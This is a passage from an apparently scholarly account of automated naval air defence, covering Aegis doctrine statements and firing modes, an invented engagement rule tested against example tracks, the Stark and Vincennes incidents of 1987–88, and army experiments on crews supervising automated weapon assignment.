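| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the statement's conditions | Can stop the engagement |

The mode names are misleading because Auto SM (SM presumably stands for Standard Missile), like Semi-Auto, fires only with the crew's consent. Only Auto-Special fires without it, leaving the crew with just a veto. Scharre does not say which steps Auto SM automates beyond those in Semi-Auto.

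Each doctrine statement has its own setting, so a crew can simultaneously use Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

A separate control, the Fire Inhibit Switch, applies in every mode and needs a key. If the key is out, or turned so that the light is red, the ship's weapons have no firing power. In Galluch's words, "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick". When the captain is ready to fire, the tactical action officer turns the key until the light is green. The switch is hardware, so a mistake in a doctrine statement cannot override it.

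Galluch had a team demonstrate each mode on a simulator. In manual, the sailors picked out a track, worked through the steps and launched in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. For Auto-Special, the team activated the statement while the key was still on red and then put a target on the screen. When the tactical action officer turned the key to green, the missiles launched within what Scharre calls "a handful of heartbeats". The officer then turned the key back. In a final run, the team let the system fire, then pressed a button to destroy the missile in flight.

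These were best-case times, because the sailors knew a hostile target was coming and did not have to identify it. The illustrative ship described earlier had about 69 seconds to launch against the slower sea-skimming missile and 22 seconds against the faster one. A practised crew could probably take one manual shot at the slower missile, but they would need almost everything to go right to get a shot at the faster one, even in Semi-Auto.

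Scharre took the hand on the key as evidence that the crew had not surrendered the decision to the machine. That is fair for a single target. The key worked as a form of consent in the demonstration because everyone knew which track the system would fire at when the light turned green. In a large attack, the key would stay on green and the system would fire at every track that met its conditions. Turning the key to red would stop a mistaken launch, but also all the launches the ship needed. The button that destroys a missile in flight is more selective, but somebody has to recognise the mistake before the missile arrives.

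### Commanders who act unless stopped

Navies already had a similar arrangement between people. Under command by negation, an admiral lets subordinate commanders fight their part of a battle without asking permission for each action. They report what they are doing or about to do, and carry on unless the admiral objects. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article published by the Australian Army Research Centre, calls this "command by veto" and traces it to radar, combat data systems and guided weapons, which gave naval commanders more information and less time to decide. It distinguishes the practice from mission command, in which a commander sets a goal and leaves subordinates to choose how to reach it.

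Auto-Special resembles command by negation because the shot goes ahead unless the person in charge objects. But a subordinate officer knows the purpose of the orders, and can hold fire when something looks wrong or warn the admiral that a case is doubtful. Command and Decision applies the conditions it has been given, and doubt doesn't affect its actions unless one of those conditions covers it. An admiral's silence after hearing a subordinate's plan is also better evidence of agreement than silence from an operator who has had five seconds to look at a new symbol.

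When an admiral commands by negation and one of the ships is in Auto-Special, the admiral may have no chance to veto a particular shot, because the missile may launch before the ship sends any report. To keep control, the admiral has to restrict beforehand which doctrine statements captains may activate and when.

Automation also made it harder for ships to coordinate. Lee, Lundy and Krill (2002) recall that engineers had predicted this in the mid-1970s, before Aegis entered service, because the new systems would be much faster and handle many more tracks. The Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the data links between ships would need major automation too.

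Suppose two ships 3 miles apart use the same statement, which applies to anything due to pass within 2 miles of the ship using it. A missile heading midway between them will pass within 1.5 miles of each, so both may fire at it. If the missile is heading for a third ship 5 miles from each of them, the statement doesn't apply on either ship.

### Who writes the statements and who switches them on

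Work on the statements begins months before a ship deploys. According to Scharre, each Aegis ship has a doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on the system. The board studies the planned missions, the region and the intelligence on likely threats, then recommends statements to the captain for approval. Montgomery adds that the crew should update the statements when the ship moves to another area. A destroyer in the western Pacific faces different missiles from one in the Persian Gulf, so it may need different limits.

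Only the captain may activate the weapons statements or delegate this authority to the tactical action officer on watch, and the captain can delegate it only through written orders. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served in three Aegis ships before he commanded his own.

The board groups the statements into packages. Crews use one package when they have time to examine each threat, and a "saturation" package when there are too many threats for people to handle. A single button can activate the whole saturation package. Galluch explained that a crew might need it because the watch team has only 10 or 12 people, who might be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats when cruise missiles arrive from several directions.

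He had also spent months at a time in the Gulf with no weapons statements active, and was comfortable with that because they were tested and ready. Activating them takes seconds. Like keeping Phalanx on standby, this works only if somebody notices the attack early enough.

Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional US destroyer sailing close to a Chinese-held reef, with Aegis set to require an operator's permission to fire and the key turned off. By the time the crew goes to battle stations, the first supersonic missile is less than five seconds away. Montgomery argues that the navy asks too much of human reactions, and she is right that a person can do almost nothing in five seconds. But Auto-Special, the automatic firing mode, would have saved the ship only if the captain had switched it on beforehand, during a peacetime passage near foreign aircraft, when a mistaken launch could have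 started a war. Her story shows how caution can lead to the loss of a ship, but not how often automatic fire would have gone wrong on similar voyages.

Montgomery and Scharre also differ on how the navy uses the system. Montgomery writes that, in navy practice, a human decision always comes before firing. Galluch described Auto-Special as a setting for "kill or be killed" situations, which he had prepared for. The accounts are consistent if Montgomery is describing normal operations and Galluch was describing a major war. Both rest on interviews with a few officers, and the orders that would settle the matter are not public.

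Scharre argues that Aegis statements capture the captain's intent, whereas operators of the army's Patriot missile system in 2003 had to rely on rules its designers had written years before. Aegis captains do have more say over the limits, but the system's designers still decide which conditions a captain can use and how the computer calculates them. A statement also records what the captain wanted when approving it, which may have been months before a track appeared.

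### An invented rule and five tracks

The following statement is invented and describes no real ship's settings:

*If an air track is not identified as friendly, is within 20 nautical miles, is flying faster than 400 knots and below 1,000 feet, and is due to pass within 2 nautical miles of the ship, engage it.*

If all the tracks in the table are within 20 miles and heading almost straight for the ship, the statement applies to a track depending on its identity, speed and altitude.

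| Track | Speed | Altitude | With a 400-knot limit | With an 80-knot limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 580 knots | 16 feet | Engage | Engage |
| Airliner, climbing | 350 knots | 12,000 feet | Ignore: too high, too slow | Ignore: too high |
| Friendly fighter, IFF failed | 450 knots | 800 feet | Engage | Engage |
| Drone | 100 knots | 500 feet | Ignore: too slow | Engage |
| Friendly helicopter, no IFF reply | 120 knots | 300 feet | Ignore: too slow | Engage |

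The rule handles the missile correctly. With an antenna 20 metres high, the radar would first detect the missile about 15 nautical miles away, or 93 seconds from the ship. That is inside the 20-mile limit, so the statement applies as soon as the system has a firm track. The radar would not detect anything flying below about 67 feet until it was inside the limit.

The airliner is safe because of its height, and at this point in its climb it is also too slow. Its identity does not protect it. The rule covers everything "not identified as friendly", which includes neutral and unknown aircraft. Just after take-off, when the airliner is still below 1,000 feet, the speed limit is its only protection. (The crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes*, who shot down a climbing airliner in 1988, made that decision themselves.)

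The friendly fighter meets every condition because its pilot is flying low and fast towards the ship with a broken transponder. At 800 feet, the fighter comes over the horizon about 45 miles away and takes a little more than three minutes to reach the 20-mile limit. In that time, an operator could match it to a flight plan, or ask the pilot to turn, then check that the track turns too. If the operator then labels the track friendly, the rule no longer applies.

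If nobody does this and the statement is in Auto-Special, the ship fires when the fighter crosses the limit. An interceptor averaging 800 metres per second would meet the fighter about 36 seconds after launch, so the crew would have that long to recognise the mistake and destroy the interceptor in flight.

Tighter limits would protect the fighter but weaken the defence. Raising the minimum speed to 500 knots would exclude the fighter and still catch the 580-knot missile, but it would also exclude any missile slower than 500 knots. Lowering the maximum altitude to 200 feet would also exclude the fighter, but it would miss a missile approaching at 600 feet. The crew has to decide whether engaging the fighter or missing a missile is more likely, and which would be worse, because the software cannot make that judgement.

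The drone, by contrast, falls outside the rule only because it is slow. If the crew lowers the minimum speed to 80 knots to include it, the rule also covers the friendly helicopter. A helicopter returning to land on the ship will always meet the condition for passing close by. An airliner landing at a coastal airport could also meet all the conditions if its final approach took it low and close to the ship.

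A crew would do better to write a second statement for tracks between 80 and 400 knots and put it in Semi-Auto. From 20 miles, the drone needs 12 minutes to reach the ship and the helicopter needs 10, so a person has time to look. The statement for faster tracks could stay in Auto-Special during an attack. This arrangement works less well against 20 drones at once, because each one needs an operator's attention. An operator's approval also doesn't guarantee a correct identification, as *Yugiri*'s shot at the A-6 showed.

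### When statements overlap

Doctrine statements that make sense separately can produce bad results together. Suppose the crew protects returning fighters with an identification rule that labels any track "assumed friendly" if it flies between 500 and 1,000 feet along a set corridor. Suppose also that the engagement rule treats tracks with this label as friendly. The fighter with the broken IFF is then safe if its pilot stays in the corridor. The system can still engage a sea-skimming missile coming the same way, because the missile is below 500 feet.

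Later, somebody lowers the corridor's floor to sea level so that it also covers helicopters coming in to land. A missile flying down the corridor is now labeled friendly, so the engagement rule doesn't apply to it. The rule itself is unchanged, and there was a good reason to change the corridor.

The number of combinations grows quickly as crews add statements. Ten statements form 45 pairs, and because each statement can be on or off, they allow 1,024 possible settings. Packages help because the crew can check a few fixed combinations instead of all of them. Galluch said his crews tested how the statements in the saturation package overlapped. That check has to be good because the captain would activate this package when people had the least time to study what it was doing.

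Operators find these interactions hard to follow. In Montgomery's interviews with people who had run Aegis, poor understanding of how the statements affect one another was a main reason for not trusting the system to fire by itself. Schmid and colleagues, writing as engineers, also warn that working out "what will the system do if I leave it alone" is "not a trivial exercise". They add that whoever supervises the system must be able to understand its behaviour as well as stop it.

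Public accounts, including Scharre's and Montgomery's, do not explain which setting prevails when one active statement puts a track in Semi-Auto and another puts the same track in Auto-Special. If the more automatic setting prevails, a broad statement written for a saturation attack could override a narrower statement's requirement for human approval.

Crews test the statements when they arrive in a new area. They activate the weapons statements with the Fire Inhibit Switch on red and check whether any ordinary traffic, such as a scheduled flight to Dubai, would have caused a launch. This is a good test because it uses the real radar and air routes without putting anyone at risk. However, it cannot reveal a rule that would fail to engage an incoming missile, because no missiles are flying during the test.

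A test in which nothing would have triggered a launch is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ordinary traffic would trigger a launch once a day on average, at random times, a three-day test still has a 5 per cent chance of recording no triggers. Traffic changes with the season and the time of day, and an aircraft with a failed transponder may not appear during the test.

Montgomery notes that rough weather and a nearby coast can make the SPY radar report objects that don't exist or miss ones that do. The navy classifies the rate of these errors, so outsiders can't calculate how often a false track would trigger a given statement. The statements that crews use are not public either. An enemy who knew their limits on speed, range and height could fly just outside them. Even at the training centre, the navy did not let Scharre record the exact words of the sailors' commands.

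### What later versions changed

By 1992 the navy had upgraded Aegis several times and was producing a version called Baseline 4. Young describes how engineers had connected the command computers to the anti-ship and anti-submarine controls, so that one system covered air, surface and submarine warfare. Later versions also defended against ballistic missiles. Captains could automate more with each addition, but they also had more to understand.

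It is less clear how the statements themselves have changed. Montgomery was still using Gersh's list of conditions 32 years after Gersh published it. The basic vocabulary may not have changed in that time, or the navy may not have published a newer list.

In 2005 Schmid and colleagues proposed much broader automation for future combat systems. Rules would draw on information from other ships and aircraft as well as the ship's own sensors, and could trigger a wider range of actions, such as alerting an officer or changing how the software processed its data. Crews would adjust some rules. For changes beyond a crew's expertise, engineers ashore would study data from the battle, test new settings and send them to the ship over a network. Their presentation does not show that the navy adopted these proposals.

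Under the plan, specialists ashore would again write some of the rules, as they did for NTDS. They have better tools for checking how a large set of rules fits together. But they are further from the ship, and a captain who receives new settings mid-campaign may understand them less well than those the ship's own board wrote. Combat since 2023 has made the speed of such changes matter in practice.

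Schmid and colleagues also suggest that the first confirmed launch of an enemy ballistic missile might be the time to switch to more aggressive identification and engagement settings, with less confirmation by commanders. A second missile may follow quickly, but a mistake about the first would relax the safeguards for every track after it.

Better rules also depend on knowing what the radar can detect that day. An essay from CIMSEC reports that US warships under missile fire in the Red Sea had not accounted for important environmental data affecting their air defence. The navy had finished the main tools and procedures for doing so many years earlier, but they never reached the fleet. A crew without those data may set a 20-mile limit for a missile that the radar will not detect until it is much closer.

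## The Stark and the Vincennes: two failures in the Persian Gulf, 1987 and 1988

During the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, both countries attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy kept warships there. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles, and her crew never fired. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying 290 people. In both cases the ship's radar tracked the aircraft for several minutes, and the people in the combat information centre misjudged what it would do.

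### Eleven minutes aboard Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry into the attack on *Stark*. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released his report with most of his timeline but without his opinions. Times below are local, and distances are in nautical miles.

At about 20:15 Captain Glenn Brindel told his tactical action officer to closely watch an Iraqi aircraft flying south over the Gulf. A US radar aircraft was tracking it, and another ship, *Coontz*, was radioing the Iraqi aircraft's position every few minutes. *Stark*'s crew first detected it on their own radar at about 20:58. Brindel had just left the bridge for his cabin, and nobody told him about the detection.

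At 21:03 the jet was 43 miles away, and an operator asked permission to send it a warning. The tactical action officer, who expected the jet to fly past harmlessly, told the operator to wait. The officer's team was preparing to record the jet's details for a routine report. At 21:05 the jet turned towards the ship, but nobody in the CIC noticed until about 21:07, as the pilot was firing his first Exocet. He fired the second at about 21:08, and the crew sent their first radio warning in the same minute. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

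Thirty-seven sailors died. The first missile's warhead did not explode, but that missile did more damage than the second because it carried its burning propellant further into the ship.

*Stark* also had a warning receiver, the SLQ-32, which detects other radars. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes its operator hearing the jet's radar lock on to the ship a second time, for seven to ten seconds. According to an official timeline in the Los Angeles Times (1987), the crew had judged that a signal from the jet came from a radar that was searching, not preparing to launch a missile. The released findings do not give the receiver's settings, so it is unclear whether a different setting would have warned the crew sooner.

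The rules of engagement did not require the Stark's crew to wait until they were attacked. A commander had the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect the ship, starting with a radio warning. The rules stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Staff officers had told the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a serious danger. Yet the crew's reports do not record them locking a fire-control radar on to any aircraft since they joined the force. Brindel also believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his tactical action officer thought it was.

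### Would automatic fire have saved the ship?

Brindel told reporters that he normally kept the Phalanx gun in manual mode. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said that in automatic mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. His concern was reasonable, since Phalanx does not check a target's identity. But the inquiry found that the gun was on standby throughout the attack, which left it less ready to fire than in manual mode.

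That finding may also explain why the gun gave no alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reports that an unnamed official found the silence troubling, because the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. On standby, the gun was presumably not searching for targets. The gun's operator had left for the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the tactical action officer, and was still away when the missiles hit.

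An Exocet flying at the ship would have met the published Phalanx tests for direction, speed and ability to hit, but the gun also needed a clear line of fire. *Stark* was heading 300 degrees and the missiles came from 270, 30 degrees to the left of her bow. Frigates of her class carry Phalanx above the hangar, near the stern, so the ship's superstructure blocked its line of fire. The crew never turned the ship to clear it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* also notes.

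Automatic mode alone would therefore probably have changed nothing. The gun might have engaged the missiles if the crew had also turned the ship in the four minutes after the jet turned towards them. Even then, success was doubtful, because a wrongly connected wire sometimes made the gun fail one of its tests, the crew had not fired it for calibration since 22 March, and it would have had to stop two missiles less than half a minute apart.

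The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp thought the combat system as a whole could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. It included anti-aircraft missiles, a 76 mm gun and chaff. None of these required automatic fire, but somebody would have had to recognise the danger a few minutes earlier. The navy reprimanded Brindel and the tactical action officer, and both left the service.

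### Flight 655, from take-off to launch

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* were firing at Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civil airlines. It was 27 minutes late, and its route led almost directly over *Vincennes*.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and testimony.

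| Local time | Distance from *Vincennes* | Recorded altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 feet | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 28 miles | 7,000 feet | The crew tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
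| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Shortly afterwards, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | about 11 miles | over 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | about 10 miles | over 12,000 feet | Two missiles leave the launchers |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

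The operator who applied the first label was following an order from the regional command that covered every track originating in Iran. A crew could relabel an aircraft as commercial if it met criteria that the navy has kept classified.

The identification supervisor reported an F-14 after seeing a reply in Mode II, the military IFF mode, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 was transmitting only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The supervisor's separate IFF unit accepted replies from a chosen distance, and he had set it to the distance of the airfield. The setting did not follow Flight 655 as it flew away, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft still on the ground. This is the most plausible explanation, although investigators could not verify the signal's source.

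### What the tapes show and what the crew reported

| | Recorded by the ship's systems | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude in the final minute | Rising from about 11,000 to over 12,000 feet | Descending, with several people recalling 6,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Speed | 371 to 385 knots | 445 or 450 knots, in two people's memory |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
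| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air route, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

At 10:22, one operator warning the aircraft by radio gave its altitude as 9,000 feet and another gave it as 10,000. Both figures agree with the tapes. Soon afterward, others in the same room reported that the aircraft was descending.

Some of the wrong altitudes that the crew remembered may date from after the missiles hit. Two operators recalled 7,800 feet, which the system recorded only once the airliner was falling. But several people testified that they had heard reports of a descent before the launch, and Fogarty accepted this. The internal circuit that carried these reports is not on the list of circuits the ship recorded, so the evidence for their timing is what witnesses remembered.

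The crew's version soon reached Washington. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, that its speed was more than 500 miles per hour, and that it was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

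### One aircraft with two track numbers

*Vincennes* first gave the airliner track number 4474. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, detected it too and reported it over the data link as 4131. The computers in *Vincennes* matched the two tracks as the same aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474.

At 10:21 the British destroyer *Manchester* used the airliner's old number, 4474, for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone in *Vincennes* who called up 4474 would now see the strike aircraft's course, speed and altitude. The tapes show that one operator called it up for five seconds at 10:22.

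The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 and 450 knots that two of the crew remembered for Flight 655. This match is the best evidence that the change caused confusion. Such confusion explains the reports of a descent less well, because the strike aircraft was above 11,000 feet when the operator looked, and its track disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, before Rogers received those reports. Tapes from the consoles used by Rogers and his closest advisers could not settle the matter, because that part of Aegis left no usable record of what they called up.

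### Did Aegis fire by itself?

The crew of the Vincennes shot down the airliner, although people often claim that Aegis did it automatically. Rogers turned the key, and three seconds later the anti-air warfare coordinator pressed the button that selected the Standard missile. The coordinator had already pressed "engage" several times, but the system kept prompting him to select a weapon first.

Another operator had asked for a guidance radar 23 times without success because the coordinator had not finished authorising it. After Rogers turned the key, the request went through, and the coordinator verbally confirmed the order to fire. The missiles launched 17 seconds after the key turned. Fogarty's released findings do not name the engagement mode, but these steps fit a setting that required human consent. Auto-Special, the fully automatic mode, would not have required them for a matching track.

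The report also gives a rare account of the doctrine statements active on an Aegis ship. One identification statement labelled an unknown track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, at least 55,000 feet up and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Flight 655 was far too low and slow to meet these conditions, so a person applied the label to it. Another statement would alert an operator to inbound aircraft 15 to 30 miles away. The airliner seems to fit this statement's conditions as the report summarises them, but no track triggered an alert, and the report does not explain why.

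One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode but under a "hold fire" order. The other was out of service.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the sailors had misread accurate data, contrary to the claim that Aegis mistook an airliner for a fighter. The tapes support the article's account. The radar could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. But once an operator had tagged the track "F-14", the large screens displayed that label with no indication of how little evidence supported it.

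### Stress, displays and a missing check

The inquiry's main explanation was human error under stress. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. The tactical information coordinator, who made most of the reports that the aircraft was descending, was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. He called out warnings whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report, thought this was the most reasonable explanation, because the altitude on the coordinator's own console was rising.

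This fits the behaviour of Liebhaber and Feher's participants, who tended to keep their first assessment of an aircraft and explain away conflicting data. But the medical specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, so they were interpreting an outcome they already knew. Stress also doesn't explain why no one else corrected the mistake.

Part of the answer is how Rogers had organised his team. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him to act as his adviser, leaving a less experienced man as anti-air warfare coordinator. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on the operators' reports. The adviser also had to talk to headquarters by radio. He passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the altitude on his own console, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*,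 a 1992 thesis posted by The Black Vault, also considers organisational and contextual factors as well as stress.

The displays made it harder to check whether an aircraft was climbing. The four large screens in front of Rogers showed each track's position and course but could not show changes in its altitude. The smaller readouts on the consoles gave altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare two readings to see a change. Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the adviser that the altitude was increasing. A single look would have shown only the current altitude, though a reading of 12,000 feet should have cast doubt on a report of 7,800.

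One screen also showed the 20-mile-wide air route as a single line, so an aircraft 3 miles from the line could look as if it had strayed. Crowe recommended a display that would show whether a track was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Defense Department planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, so its plans addressed both explanations.

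Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this report alone settled the decision, and argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 report. If Crowe was right, better displays might not have saved the airliner, and the order to label every track from Iran "assumed enemy" deserves more of the blame. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance.

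### Warnings without an answer

Flight 655 never replied to the crew's warnings. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, an inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, found that the crew had used the wrong frequency and addressed a non-existent Iranian F-14. Fogarty's transcripts only partly support this second-hand summary. The crew sent some warnings on a military frequency, and at least one of these addressed an "Iranian F-14", but Fogarty also counts four on the international civil distress frequency.

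Even a pilot who heard those four warnings might not have known at first that they were for him. The three from *Vincennes* gave a course and speed, with an altitude or position, for an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, but not the IFF code that Flight 655 was transmitting. Only the last warning, which *Sides* sent no more than about a minute before Rogers turned the key, referred to the aircraft's Mode III code. Fogarty found that the navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling. US ships in the Gulf also had only one radio for civil aviation frequencies, which they kept on the distress channel. Changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour, so the crew couldn't quickly ask air traffic controllers about the flight.

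The navy's orders listed a fire-control radar lock as another way to get a pilot's attention. Airliners normally have no equipment to detect a lock, so a ship's crew expecting a reaction could mistake an airliner's steady course for defiance.

### The gunboats and the captain

Rogers was giving much of his attention to the gunboats. *Vincennes* had gone north at high speed after gunboats fired at her helicopter, and she opened fire at 10:13. At 10:20 a round jammed in her forward gun, so the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other one. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the CIC. Crist found that Rogers considered the boats the most immediate threat and relied on his adviser's spoken reports about the aircraft.

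Military Wiki's *Iran Air Flight 655* notes that some analysts blame reckless and aggressive behaviour by Rogers and other US commanders. The official record offers some support for this. *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, which the rules of engagement generally prohibited but allowed in pursuit of attackers who still posed a threat. Before giving permission to fire, headquarters asked Rogers to confirm that the boats weren't leaving, and he replied that they were closing. They were closing partly because both US ships were also heading towards them at high speed. But the helicopter's crew said the boats had fired first, and Crowe held Iran chiefly responsible for the tragedy.

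The captain of *Sides* judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He cited the distance at which it would pass his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals from the aircraft, and previous experience. The first reason did not apply to *Vincennes*, because the airliner was flying towards her, but the others did. The crew of *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and some of them had recognised the aircraft as a commercial flight. An officer in *Vincennes* also suggested to Rogers that it was a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

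Rogers had so little time to question the F-14 report because of the fight. The people who made the wrong reports were supposed to be watching the air, so the fight does not explain their errors.

### What crews expected after Stark

After the attack on *Stark*, the navy revised its rules of engagement to make clear that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. It also warned airlines that aircraft approaching US ships without answering could be at risk. But the orders *Stark*'s crew had in 1987 already contained the sentence about not absorbing a first attack. The revision changed the emphasis more than the basic right to fire, and the reprimands gave captains another reason to act early.

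The link to the *Vincennes* crew's thinking is less direct. The adviser did not list *Stark* among the five things he said had influenced him: a warning of an attack around the 4 July holiday, the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, an earlier F-14 that had used the same Mode II code, an Iranian patrol aircraft nearby, and the gunboats. In April 1988 US and Iranian forces had also fought a day-long battle in the same area, during which the crew of *Wainwright* fired at an Iranian jet that ignored their warnings.

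The crew's experience was also misleading. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only 2 were airliners. A sailor could easily conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military. But the ships had chosen which aircraft to challenge, and the Omani control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July.

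Civil flights and F-14 patrols were closer in number among departures from Bandar Abbas. Fogarty counts ten civil flights scheduled for that day, though several share a flight number and departure time, so there may have been only six aircraft. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from the airfield in the preceding week. On three of the previous four days, that patrol had started at about 10:30, soon after the time of day Flight 655 took off. The crew could reasonably suspect an F-14, but they were wrong to treat the identification as settled after a single IFF reply that was never repeated.

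The navy disciplined nobody for the shootdown. In a memorandum included in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), the Defense Secretary also withdrew an administrative censure that Crist had reported. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, according to Military Wiki.

### What the firing key prevented

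Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles, and his adviser wanted him to. He held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft to support the report that it was an F-14. At 380 knots, the airliner took nearly a minute and a half to fly the next 9 miles. The firing key therefore prevented an earlier launch and gave the crew time to find their mistake.

The crew used the time to send more warnings and pass on more reports, but nobody checked the altitude for Rogers. He believed he had to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, partly because Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles. The key let him stop a launch he did not want, but it was no safeguard once false reports had persuaded him to fire.

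A program would not necessarily have done worse than Rogers. Under the invented doctrine statement in the previous section, the system would have ignored Flight 655, just as it ignored the climbing airliner in that example. But under a statement that required it to engage anything labelled "assumed enemy" within 20 miles, it would have fired well before Rogers did.

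## Whether operators can intervene: experiments, self-defence systems and Patriot, 1979 to 2003

The false reports that misled Captain Rogers came from people. When a program picks the wrong target, the person in charge has to notice in time to stop it. Project Cornfield's 1958 experiment compared automatic control with varying amounts of human help, but only against a light attack. The US Army, whose missile crews did similar work on land, measured parts of the problem in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2003 its Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

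### Crews that overloaded at eight aircraft

The AN/TSQ-73 was an army computer system that coordinated several anti-aircraft missile units. Its software could quickly rank threats and assign weapons by itself. Jorgensen and Strub (1979), in *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA)*, thought that a human director with enough time would choose better than the software. They expected crews to work by hand until there were too many aircraft, then switch to automatic and keep watching in case they had to override the computer. Their 1975 experiment was meant to find the point at which a crew should switch.

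Three officers and six enlisted men took part, after spending about three weeks getting used to a prototype. One operator identified aircraft at the left-hand console, and whoever sat at the right-hand one assigned a missile unit to each hostile aircraft. The officer either stood behind the operators or took the right-hand console himself. The crews worked through simulated raids on six consecutive nights, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., while the computer recorded when they pressed each switch.

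On average, a crew took 208 seconds to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a weapon to it, and 57 seconds to identify a friendly one. Each extra aircraft in a wave added about two seconds to the time needed for an identification. Wave size had a much larger effect on weapon assignment times, which were already rising steeply at eight aircraft and peaked at 176 seconds per aircraft in waves of 16.

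In still larger waves the assignment time fell back to about 100 seconds, but crews also assigned weapons to a smaller share of the hostile aircraft they identified. The share dropped from about 70 per cent to 49 per cent in waves of 25 or more. Jorgensen and Strub suspected that the operators had begun making quicker but poorer choices.

Putting the officer at the console cut the average assignment time from 131 seconds to 92, presumably because he no longer had to tell someone else what to do. A crew with more than a year on the project took 63 seconds on aircraft that took the others 82. Over the six nights, the identification operators got faster but the weapon assigners got slower. Jorgensen and Strub tentatively attributed the slowdown to fatigue, which could have hidden any benefit from practice.

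These results are a good argument for automating weapon assignment in a large raid. They are much weaker support for the second half of the plan, in which the crew supervises, because every crew in the experiment worked by hand. In automatic mode, the crews would have had to find mistakes in the computer's assignments when there were already too many aircraft for them to handle. If checking an aircraft took as long as identifying a friendly one did in the experiment, an operator could check about one a minute, whereas the ship in the earlier example had 22 seconds to launch against a fast sea-skimming missile.

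### Letting the computer ask for help

Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, came closer to testing supervision. They recruited 24 people from schools and universities in northern Virginia and sat them in front of a simulated air-defence console. Aircraft moved down a radar screen for about a minute before they came into range. The participants had to decide which to shoot, and earned six cents for each aircraft they classified correctly.

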